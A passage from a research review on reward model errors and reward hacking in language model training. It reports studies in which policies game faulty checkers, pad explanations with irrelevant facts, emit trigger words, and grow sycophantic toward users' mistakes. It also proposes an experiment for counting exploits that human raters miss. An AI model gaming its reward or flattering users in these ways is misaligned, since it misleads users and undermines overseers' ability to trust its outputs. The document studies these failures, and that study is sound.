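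The four newer models had the opposite bias. Padding the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 8 to 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the usual preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

The hedging test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer. The reward models' accuracy in ranking that answer above a flatly stated wrong one fell by 23 points on average. They also usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged.

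The sycophancy test covered only questions that a reward model got right on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues also found that the reward models favored certain positions in a list of options, and that rewards varied slightly with how typical a text was of particular language models.

Some of these biases were easy to reduce without retraining. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, *h*. Fein and colleagues averaged *h* over padded answers and over short ones, took the difference, and scaled it to a length of one. This gives a direction *p* that stands for verbosity, which they then removed from every response:

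h_new = h − (p·h)p

Using the same method with hedged and unhedged answers cut the average hedging penalty from 23 points to about zero. For three of the four newer models, it also recovered most of the accuracy lost to padding. Position bias shrank in three of the five models, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 never fell by more than a point.

This correction worked poorly for sycophancy and for the preference for particular writing styles. On one group of questions, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model accepted a user's wrong suggestion 37% of the time before the correction and 16% after. But on questions the model had got wrong by itself, its acceptance of correct suggestions also fell, from 57% to 17%. Reward models seem to represent helpful and harmful agreement similarly, so removing one direction reduces both.

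### Gibberish still scores highly

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that models this strong still make absurd mistakes. They ran two attacks on each of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork models and compared the resulting text with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

| Average reward | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
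| Random gibberish | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Gibberish from the first attack | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Gibberish from the second attack | 43.8 | 14.8 |

Between 93% and 100% of the attack texts outscored GPT-5's answer. On one prompt, which asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, a jumble of programming terms and scraps of several languages scored 43.8, while GPT-5's story scored 30.6.

Even the best reward models have errors that any reader would catch. But a policy that starts out writing ordinary prose may never find them, because random gibberish scored badly and the attacks ran without a KL penalty. Both of the attacked reward models had 8 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether larger ones are harder to exploit.

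### Size and the biases that readers miss

These biases differ in how easily a reader would notice them. Gibberish is obvious. Readers can see that an answer is long, but they may mistake length for thoroughness, much as the medical rubrics rewarded answers for mentioning things. Flattery is easy for an outsider to spot but harder for the person being flattered. A confident error is harder still, because a reader who doesn't already know the answer can't detect it from the text. None of these papers tested readers, so this ordering is a judgment, but it fits the finding that people approved many wrong outputs from Wen and colleagues' trained policies.

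Two of the Skywork models, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, allow a fairly clean comparison of sizes because both came from the Qwen3 family and had the same reward training. The rows are ordered from the easiest bias to notice to the hardest.

| Bias | 0.6B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is padded | 12 points | 14 points |
| Sides with a user's wrong answer | 43% | 24% |
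| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 31 points | 23 points |
| Average strength of correlation with particular models' styles | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The top row, the bias people notice most easily, got slightly worse in the larger reward model, while the biases that are harder to notice shrank. If larger reward models mainly removed the errors that people notice, the top row should have improved the most. Given a hedged correct answer and an unhedged wrong one, the smaller model chose correctly 28% of the time and the larger one 53%, which is barely better than chance.

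This is some evidence against uneven reduction, but it comes from a single pair of models scoring fixed answers, with no policy optimizing against them. The length bias is also unusual because it was probably a side effect of how the developers curated the data. The sycophancy figures cover somewhat different questions for each model, because they include only the questions that model first got right.

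Comparisons between less closely matched models show less benefit from size. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compared reward models with 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters. When the more stylish of two responses was also the better one, they chose it 87%, 88% and 93% of the time. When the stylish response was the worse one, they chose correctly only 46%, 50% and 52% of the time. The models had different training data, so size may not explain even these small gains. Even the 70-billion-parameter model was close to guessing when the more stylish response was worse, which leaves a policy plenty of room to exploit it.

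### How a small tilt grows

A reward model need not favor agreement strongly for a policy to learn it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why. Under the standard objective, with a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Possible responses to a mistaken user can be divided into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. Optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing responses, divided by the same average among correcting ones. If rewards are equally spread out in both groups and agreeing responses score Δ higher on average, this factor is e^(Δ/β).

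Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting policy agrees with the mistake 20% of the time and that agreement leads by half a point.

| β | Factor | Agreement after optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% |

Every row uses the same reward model, and only the optimization pressure changes. If the starting policy almost never agrees with mistakes, optimization has little of this agreement to amplify at first. Strong pressure can also reverse the direction if a few of the correcting responses have extremely high rewards, because the exponential gives those responses most of the weight.

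To find out how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user stated a wrong belief. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to agree with the user and 64 when instructed to correct the user. Public reward models then scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

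The tilt also predicted the effect of optimization. When the researchers ran best-of-*n* with a different language model, agreement rose with *n* on prompts where the reward favored it and fell on the others. So optimization does not make a policy more sycophantic everywhere, and with this reward it should reduce sycophancy on most prompts. However, a PPO-trained version of the same language model was more sycophantic overall than the version before PPO.

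Shapira and colleagues trace the bias toward agreement to the people who label the data. They prove that, with unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit the raters' choices exactly, agreement gets the higher average reward whenever the raters' average log-odds favor it. This average can favor correction even when raters choose agreement more often, because a few strong rejections of agreement can outweigh many mild preferences for it. Suppose that in nine of ten pairs, raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time, but in the tenth they prefer it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward model favors correction.

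By this argument, the tilt is rater error, and a larger reward model should reproduce it. The three reward models in the study had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and all three had a tilt on a similar share of prompts. That seems to conflict with the drop from 43% to 24% in the Skywork pair. The Skywork comparison is better controlled because its two models shared training data, while these three differed in architecture and data as well as size. It is also possible that size helps only when the labels mostly favor the truth, as carefully curated labels may.

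The 30–40% figure may partly reflect writing style. The instructions to agree probably made the responses warmer and more assertive, and a reward model might score such writing higher whether or not it agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or tone.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Developers usually deal with biases one at a time, as they find them. In Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the correction was a penalty on length during reinforcement learning:

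corrected reward = reward − λ × (tokens / 100)

Every run used the 8-billion-parameter, Llama-based Skywork reward model. The team did not retrain it or replace it with a larger one. They changed only λ, which they set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy four times at each setting.

| | No penalty | With the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
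| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses by about a sixth, as intended. But the policy also became more confident, its confidence predicted correctness less well, and it answered many more trivia questions wrongly. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and sycophancy did not change reliably. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

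Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Features such as length and confidence are correlated with each other and with quality, so when a developer stops rewarding one, the policy can earn reward through another. In this case, a length penalty could plausibly lead to more confident answers, because hedges add words. Reward models already score hedged answers lower, and Fein and colleagues had measured a hedging penalty of 27 points in this reward model. Once every token is penalized, dropping hedges raises the reward both by shortening the answer and by avoiding the hedging penalty.

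This is the most direct evidence so far that optimization pressure can move from one flaw to another, in this case from a feature readers can see to one they often can't. The mechanism is still uncertain. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while trivia accuracy fell by 15, and a preference for confident wording doesn't obviously explain why the policy got fewer answers right. The length penalty may also have damaged the policy more generally. At its strongest, it subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens, which is a lot for a reward model that gave GPT-5's answers an average of 17.5 in the gibberish experiment. A useful follow-up would first remove the reward model's bias against hedging, using Fein and colleagues' method, and then apply the same length penalty. If accuracy still fell, the preference for confident wording could not be the main cause.

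The result also concerns a targeted correction, which differs from switching to a larger reward model. A length penalty changes only one preference, whereas going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in the Skywork pair reduced both sycophancy and the hedging penalty. A larger reward model would risk the same kind of substitution only if it fixed some biases but left related ones in place.

### Why the usual tests miss the substitution

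Developers normally test a reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response in the set is known.

Suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and quality, which are unrelated to one another in the test set. A developer removes length from the reward. The test results look excellent, because the reward no longer depends on length and its correlation with quality rises from 0.58 to 0.71.

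The policy's own responses are different, however. Its longer answers tend to be less confident (a correlation of −0.5) and slightly better (0.3). If the features are normally distributed and β is 1, optimization raises each feature by the sum of its covariances with whatever the reward contains. With every feature starting at an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the averages after optimization are:

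| What the reward contains | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, confidence and quality | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Confidence and quality | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Confidence doubles, even though its reward is the same in both rows, because the reward for length had been limiting it. Quality falls because the policy's longer answers were somewhat better. With different correlations, the same correction would have raised quality and left confidence unchanged, and the test set would have looked the same.

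Something similar happens with real reward models. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) proposed estimating how reward depends on length across many prompts and subtracting the effect. When Lamparth and colleagues applied the method to the five reward models that Fein's team had tested, the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-*n* compares responses to the same prompt, and within a prompt the four newer models now favored shorter answers. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points for the Allen Institute's model.

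Shinoda and colleagues got even starker results with the same method. Their 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy rose from 50% to 80% when the stylish response was the worse one, and fell from 88% to 60% when it was the better one. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so a developer who looked only at the total would have seen no change.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing a policy against the corrected reward, then measuring the correctness of its outputs along with several other features, including length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. However, their method can only find biases that someone thought to measure.

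The example suggests how a larger reward model could cause a similar shift without any new flaw. If it stopped favoring length but still favored confidence, policies trained against it could become more confident. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

### Errors that reward models share

Another way to reduce a reward model's errors is to average several reward models, on the theory that each makes different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*, using models that are now old. They found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data could give very different rewards to the outputs of an optimized policy. When a policy was trained against one reward model, its score from another often did not improve, even though both reward models were trained on the same data.

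Averaging the scores of several reward models helped, and it helped more when the models had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But some exploits survived because every reward model made the same mistake. In the helpfulness test, for example, policies drifted towards writing answers as lists.

The worked example from the first section shows what averaging can and can't do. Suppose that half of the model error is common to all the reward models and the other half is independent. Averaging *k* models divides only the independent part of the variance by *k*. At two standard deviations, the result is:

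| Models averaged | Quality | Rater error | Shared model error | Independent model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0 |

Five models remove most of the independent error, and five hundred would remove little more. The shared errors grow slightly, as rater error did in the original example.

Among Fein and colleagues' five reward models, DeBERTa erred in one direction on length and the four newer models erred in the other, so averaging them would cancel some of the bias. But all five penalized hedging, which averaging would not fix. Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges had the same problem.

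Part of a small reward model's error comes from accidents of training, such as its random starting weights or the order of the data. An ensemble averages out these errors, and a larger model may be less sensitive to the accidents in the first place. If size had no other effect, larger reward models would lose their individual errors but keep the ones they share, including those of the raters. This would produce the mild displacement in the table.

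But a larger reward model may also detect errors that every small one misses, and averaging a hundred small models would not catch those errors. The Skywork pair suggests that this matters, since the larger model resisted wrong suggestions much better even though both had the same training data. The extra capacity can also do harm, because a larger model could learn rater habits that are too subtle for a small one to learn.

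Unlike a single large reward model, an ensemble also gives the developer several scores to compare for each response. When the scores differ sharply, the developer can distrust a high average or use the lowest score instead. This works for gibberish that only one member scores highly, but not for a confident wrong answer that every member scores highly, because the scores then agree.

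## Which grading errors get exploited: tests with an exact answer

A reward model can make generous errors, which give credit to wrong outputs, and strict errors, which deny credit to right ones. Accuracy counts both equally, although they can affect training very differently. On tasks where a program can compute the right answer, researchers can add one kind of error at a time and measure exactly how much it harms training.

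### Seven ways to break an exact checker

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task from computer security. A rulebook allows or blocks each action that a software agent requests, based on ten facts such as the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains personal data. The policy model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

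The facts can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can try them all. For each decision, it finds every minimal set of facts that determines the decision regardless of the other facts. An explanation's precision, P, is the share of its cited facts that belong to at least one of these sets. Its recall, R, is the share of the best-matching set that it cites. The true reward is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excess length or for stating the wrong decision.

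The team then built seven checkers, each with a fault at one stage, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each for 150 steps. With the exact checker, the true reward rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. The table shows how far below 0.871 the other runs ended. "Misranking" is the chance that a checker ranks the worse of two test explanations higher.

| Fault | Average lean | Misranking | True reward lost, by run |
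|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the stated decision and ignores the reasons | Generous | 0.45 | 0.158 |
| Checks only that the cited facts are enough to settle the decision | Generous | 0.21 | 0.204, 0.232 |
| Checks only recall, so irrelevant facts cost nothing | Generous | 0.19 | 0.179 |
| Misreads each fact as cited or uncited 5% of the time | Strict | 0.08 | 0.051 |
| The same, 15% of the time | Strict | 0.19 | 0.193, 0.223 |
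| The same, 30% of the time | Strict | 0.35 | 0.230 |
| Confuses related facts with each other | Generous | 0.04 | 0.027, 0.065 |
| Uses a rulebook with one rule missing | Strict | 0.07 | −0.003, 0.031 |
| Has a language model pick out the cited facts | Strict | 0.09 | 0.006 |

The two runs with the exact checker ended at 0.838 and 0.905, so losses below about 0.07 may be chance. A policy that learned nothing would have lost 0.14. Training with the checker that graded only the decision lost almost as much, because nearly every explanation stated the right decision. The training algorithm compares eight explanations of the same decision and learns nothing when all eight get the same score, which happened in 137 of the 150 steps.

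With the second and third checkers, the policy ended below its starting point, having learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts. One explanation said that a request was blocked because an intern with no authentication and two earlier violations had tried to email personal data and credentials to a public website. Only three of the eight facts it cited mattered. Precision was 3/8 and recall was 1, for a true reward of 0.55, but the faulty checker gave it a perfect 1. The padded explanations were no longer than those from before training, so a developer watching only length would have missed the change.

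### Generous errors and strict errors

If a checker makes only strict errors, it rejects some right answers but never accepts a wrong one. As long as it accepts some right answers, the policy can learn to write its right answers in a form that passes. Generous errors let wrong answers earn reward too. If every output exploits these errors, all the rewards are equal and training no longer favors right answers.

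*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error by adding them to an exact checker for long sums. In the strictest version, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Training took longer, but accuracy still rose. One model switched to Chinese, and another added repetitive English words that somehow made the language detector misclassify its answers.

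In the generous versions, the checker credited any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and mostly still did the sum correctly. When the word was "python", the policy wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python" and 85.6% with the exact checker.

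The grading error was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the policy tended to do when it used each trigger word. Egashira and colleagues found that the two most important factors were how often the policy initially produced the trigger and whether outputs containing it tended to be correct. Rare triggers that tended to appear with wrong answers became even rarer during training.

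A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the trained policy would be. One checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, above or below. The researchers then halved the range so that it accepted near misses on only one side. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to a worse policy, probably because it pushed the answers consistently in one direction.

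Random errors do less harm because a policy can't learn to trigger them. If a checker credits wrong answers with probability *f* and rejects right ones with probability *m*, right answers earn 1 − *m* on average and wrong ones earn *f*. The lead of right answers is

1 − m − f

With both probabilities at 20%, the lead is 0.6, so training is slower but still improves the policy. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports that training generally works while the lead is positive, although at the same lead, a high rate of generous errors often harms training more than a high rate of strict ones. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed all the rewards for a random 20% of prompts in each round of training on programming problems. The policy's average score was 0.884, compared with 0.890 without the reversals.

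Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that generous checkers caused about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones for the same amount of misranking. The estimate adjusts for how many training steps changed the policy. Without that adjustment, their main experiment shows little difference. The 15% misreading fault and the recall-only fault produced the same amount of misranking, and the damage was 0.21 (averaged over two runs) for the first and 0.18 for the second.

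Their replication with different software is more convincing. In it, 15% misreading caused a drop of less than 0.02, while recall-only checking caused a drop of 0.12 and the sufficiency fault (the second row of the table) caused one of 0.08 to 0.09 under the same training setup. The policy ended below its exact-checker control in all ten replication runs with the sufficiency fault, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 in the original experiment. The team tested several explanations for this gap, but none accounted for it. Random misreading is also not a purely strict error, since it sometimes gives undeserved credit too.

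Some grading errors that accept wrong answers do no measurable harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied an existing set of programming tests that lets some wrong programs pass. It reports that these errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points and left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

### When exploits outgrow right answers

An exploit and a right answer can earn exactly the same reward, and training may still favor the exploit. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind in which a program checks the answers.) They assume a checker with no strict errors and divide outputs into correct ones (C), exploits (E) and rejected ones (N). For each group, *s* is the direction in which the network's weights would have to move to make that group more likely.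 Formally, it is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability. If *q* is the share of exploits among credited outputs, then under idealized training with tiny, exact steps, *q* grows when

(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_N) + q · |s_E − s_C|² > 0

The first term measures a side effect of training the policy away from rejected outputs and towards correct ones. This training may also favor exploits over correct outputs, or work against them. The second term measures the exploits' own effect on training. It is never negative, and it grows as exploits become more common.

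In one of the paper's simulations, the average directions, ignoring components that are zero, are (1, −1) for correct outputs, (1, 1) for exploits and (0, −0.5) for rejected outputs. The difference between exploits and correct outputs is (0, 2), and the difference between correct and rejected outputs is (1, −0.5). The first term is therefore 0 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = −1, and the second is 4*q*. Their sum, −1 + 4*q*, is positive when *q* is above 1/4, so exploits gain on correct outputs if they start as more than a quarter of the outputs the checker credits.

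| Starting share of exploits, *q* | Left side of the condition | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | Rises |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | Falls |

In the middle row, correctness rises at first even though the exploits' share is growing, because the checker credits more outputs. With two thirds of outputs credited at the start, the equations show that the extra credited outputs initially raise correctness by 0.035 per unit of training time, while the growing share of exploits lowers it by 0.006. In the bottom row, the gain is 0.031 and the loss is 0.037, so correctness falls from the start.

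Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace each digit in a sequence according to a table. The checker tested only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong, so copying the hint gave a wrong answer that passed. During training, the share of outputs that passed rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

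The researchers had already taught the model to copy the hint, and exploits outnumbered correct outputs in both starting models. The experiment confirms that exploits can take over, but it doesn't test whether they would still do so if they were less common at the start.

### What a larger reward model would have to remove

In the simplest version of the theory, each possible output has its own adjustable weight. The condition for an exploit to become more likely relative to the right answer is then that the policy already produces the exploit more often. This makes it possible to calculate the effects of different improvements to a reward model.

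Suppose that a policy answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time. A small reward model credits the right answer and ten wrong ones. The policy gives one of these wrong answers 8% of the time and each of the other nine 2% of the time. One larger reward model rejects only the nine rare wrong answers, and another rejects only the common one. The last column gives the share of right answers once training has raised the share of credited outputs to 99%. The calculation treats all rejected outputs as a single output.

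| Reward model | Wrong answers credited at the start | Right answers with best-of-*n* | Right answers after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 26% | 16% | 13% |
| Larger, rejects the nine rare ones | 8% | 38% | 7% |
| Larger, rejects the common one | 18% | 22% | 47% |

With enough draws, best-of-*n* picks at random among credited answers, so the reward model that credits the fewest wrong answers does best. In reinforcement learning, an answer that is already common gains faster, so its lead keeps growing. The reward model that credits only 8% of wrong answers then trains the worst policy, because it still credits the one wrong answer that can outgrow the right one. Training with this reward model also starts with fewer credited outputs, so it takes longer to reach 99% credited, which gives that wrong answer more time to extend its lead.

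Real networks share weights between outputs, so nine rare exploits that all rely on padding could grow together like one common exploit. The example still illustrates why total accuracy is the wrong summary of a reward model. Two reward models with the same accuracy can differ in how many of their errors are generous and in how easily a policy can reach those errors. Gupta and Joshi call a generous error exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A larger reward model removes overoptimization only if it removes the exploitable errors.

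A larger judge sometimes seems to remove most of these errors. Plesner and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against two judges that predicted whether programs would pass their tests, then ran the tests to get the true score.

| Source of reward | Best true score | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
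| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

Both judges recognized more than 90% of the passing results, so strict errors were not the main difference between them. A larger share of the smaller judge's approvals was wrong, and its policy peaked early, then got worse while the judge's reward kept rising. This fits with scale helping by removing generous errors. But each judge had only one run and graded a different policy's programs, so the smaller judge's approvals may look worse partly because its policy wrote worse programs.

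Judges with around 70 billion parameters can still make errors that any reader would catch. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which researchers submitted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase instead of an answer. On average, Llama-3-70B approved 80.6% of these empty responses and Qwen2.5-72B approved 66.8%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. All three are older models. When researchers trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In the rubric experiment, by contrast, the strong judge gave about a seventh as many false credits as the weak one.

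### Where the exact answers stop

A developer can't tell from the reward record which of these cases applies. Moya and colleagues prove that, if the checker accepts every right answer, the training record looks the same whether the credited outputs are all correct or include some exploits. The developer needs information from outside the reward. In the digit task, the researchers checked a random quarter of the credited outputs, about 72 per run, and used the results to steer training away from exploits. Final correctness was 95.2%, compared with 2.2% without the checks.

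That worked because a program supplied the correct labels. Tasks with an exact answer have no rater error, so they can show how a policy exploits a faulty checker but not whether people would notice the exploit. The padded security explanations, for example, might seem thorough to a reader, but Arunkumar and colleagues did not show them to anyone.

An exact checker can still reward bad answers if its definition of quality is flawed. When the team tested its models on real access rules, the model that had learned to pad got the highest average score, 0.779, while the others scored between 0.728 and 0.750. These differences were within the margin of error, but the formula did not penalize padding enough for the scores to reveal it.

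Open-ended work, such as an essay or medical advice, has no exact checker. The outside labels would have to come from people or other models, and a correction based on those labels would not remove any exploit that the labelers approved.

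## An experiment that could tell the outcomes apart

No published experiment seems to have varied the size of the reward model and then counted the exploits that people miss. The design proposed below would do both, and its numbers are suggestions. It needs more raters and training runs than most earlier studies had, but no new technology.

### Thirty training runs

The experiment would use reward models of three sizes from one family, such as 0.6, 4 and 32 billion parameters, and policies of two sizes, such as 4 and 14 billion. All the reward models would train on the same comparisons, so that a larger one could not do better because of better data. Each of the six pairings would run five times, with a newly trained reward model each time, for a total of 30 runs.

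Many of the earlier studies had one run per setting, but five would make a collapse much harder to miss. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge against which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, although the runs differed only in their random seed. A researcher with one run would have had an even chance of missing the collapse. With five runs, the chance falls to about one in 32. Gupta and Joshi also found that 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so the smallest and largest settings would be worth repeating with another model family.

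Researchers can vary the optimization pressure without extra runs by saving each policy as it passes fixed KL divergences, say 5, 10, 20 and 40 nats, and scoring every saved version. They should compare reward models at equal divergence and again at equal accuracy, because in the worked example from the first section, the same improvement counted as displacement under one comparison and as uneven reduction under the other.

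The runs also have to be long enough for exploits to appear. Gupta and Joshi report that when Wang, Hao and colleagues planted bonuses in a judge's scores, the policies that exploited a bonus took between 68 and 478 steps to do so.

### Questions that hurried raters get wrong

The tasks need a known answer that a hurried rater often gets wrong. QuALITY, the reading test from Wen and colleagues' experiment, still fits. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people recruited online got 51.5% right on some of its hardest questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, would be too hard. Participants got only 9.5% right, so their labels would be mostly noise. Programming problems with hidden tests would make a good second task.

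As in the earlier experiment, each policy would pick an answer and argue for it. Raters would compare 20,000 pairs of these responses, with three minutes per pair, and the reward models would train on their choices. Each policy should write half of the responses, so that neither policy's style is new to the reward models. The policies, the reward models and the raters should all have the full passage. In the original human study, the models didn't get the full passage because of bugs.

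A pilot should check that raters tend to make the same mistakes, with perhaps eight of ten choosing the same wrong response in a pair. Otherwise a larger reward model will have hardly any rater error to copy.

### Four scores for every output

The researchers would then score the policies' outputs in four ways:

- the proxy reward
- verdicts from fresh raters, recruited like the people who made the labels and working under the same time limit
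- verdicts from a panel of stronger judges from other model families
- the truth, from the answer key or the hidden tests

Comparing the proxy reward with the fresh raters' verdicts measures model error. Comparing those verdicts with the answer key measures rater error, which the split-data check that Bai and colleagues used would miss. The answer key also lets researchers count how many wrong outputs a panel misses before they rely on one to judge essays or medical advice.

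Programs can compute the proxy reward and the ground-truth score for every output, while people and the panel judge a sample. The answer key covers only the final answer, so a program should also check that each quotation appears in the passage, because a right answer with invented evidence is also a problem.

In this experiment, an output is an exploit if it is wrong and the reward model scores it above the average score of the starting policy's correct answers to the same question. The exploit rate is the share of all outputs that are exploits. It differs from the exploitation rate in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which is a share of newly credited criteria.

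### More time, or an assistant

New raters would judge a sample of exploits under four conditions, with either three or twenty minutes and with or without help from an AI assistant. The miss rate is the share of exploits they approve. Half of the outputs in every condition should be correct. If there were no correct outputs, a rater could score perfectly by rejecting everything, and if the share varied between conditions, raters who saw more wrong answers might become more suspicious.

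Whether AI help makes raters more accurate depends on what the AI shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, using nine versions of an AI fact-checker. They focused on 280 sentences the fact-checker was unsure about. When raters saw only its search results and quoted evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on the sentences it had judged correctly, and did not fall on those it had misjudged. When they also saw its reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy reached 86% on the sentences it had judged correctly, but they did significantly worse than raters without help on those it had misjudged.

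An exploit that fools a hurried person may well fool the assistant too, so the assistant in this experiment should show raters evidence but not its verdict. Each rater should also stay in one condition and see outputs from all the reward models in random order, because Jain and colleagues found that the effect of help changed with practice. In a later round, raters were more accurate on their own, the evidence no longer helped them, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate.

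Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that people mostly benefit from an AI's correct suggestions and seldom catch its mistakes. They showed participants the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Breaking each question into parts and leaving people the parts the AI was unsure of raised accuracy by 25 points on QuALITY but did not improve accuracy at detecting deception.

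*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results from an assistant for checking cases in which a defendant never responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and its correct advice raised their accuracy more than the mistakes they missed lowered it. The evidence is mixed, so it is hard to predict how an assistant would affect the miss rate, which is a good reason to test one.

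### Undetected exploits

The main result would be the share of all outputs that are exploits and get past the raters:

undetected exploits = exploit rate × miss rate

Suppose that with a small reward model, 40% of outputs are exploits and raters miss 20% of them. Undetected exploits then make up 8% of outputs. Suppose that with a larger reward model, only 12% of outputs are exploits but raters miss 70% of them, so undetected exploits make up 8.4% of outputs.

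The exploits that raters catch have dropped from 32% of outputs to 3.6%. A developer who relied on raters would see a large improvement, but people who use the answers would run into undetected exploits about as often as before. With an exploit rate of 12%, the larger reward model reduces undetected exploits only if raters miss fewer than two thirds of the exploits.

### Why the remaining exploits look subtler

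The main mistake to avoid in interpreting the results is treating a higher miss rate as proof that individual exploits have become subtler. The miss rate can also rise when a reward model removes the easy exploits, because the remaining ones are harder to spot on average, even if they haven't changed.

Suppose raters miss 10% of easy-to-spot exploits and 90% of hard-to-spot ones, whichever reward model trained the policy. The table shows two ways a larger reward model could change the mix. All figures except the miss rate are shares of all outputs.

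| | Easy exploits | Hard exploits | Exploit rate | Miss rate | Undetected exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward model | 35% | 5% | 40% | 20% | 8.0% |
| Larger one, fewer easy exploits | 3% | 5% | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| Larger one, fewer easy and more hard exploits | 3% | 9% | 12% | 70% | 8.4% |

If the larger reward model only removes easy exploits, the share of exploits that people miss triples. Reporting only that increase would be accurate but misleading, because the number of undetected exploits falls by 40%.

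The last row has the same totals as the earlier example, and it shows that the total number of undetected exploits can mislead too. Hard exploits almost doubled, but the larger reward model also removed the easy exploits that raters used to overlook, so the total barely changed. From the total alone, this would look like uneven reduction. Researchers should therefore count each kind of exploit separately. They could sort exploits by type of error, such as an invented quotation or a misread sentence, without knowing which reward model was involved.

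They should also compare miss rates on only the questions where both reward models led the policy to the same wrong answer. With 2,000 test questions and an exploit rate of 12% for the larger reward model, there can be at most about 240 such questions. If the miss rate still rises on these questions, the policy has learned to argue for the same mistakes more convincingly.

### Planting flaws of known visibility

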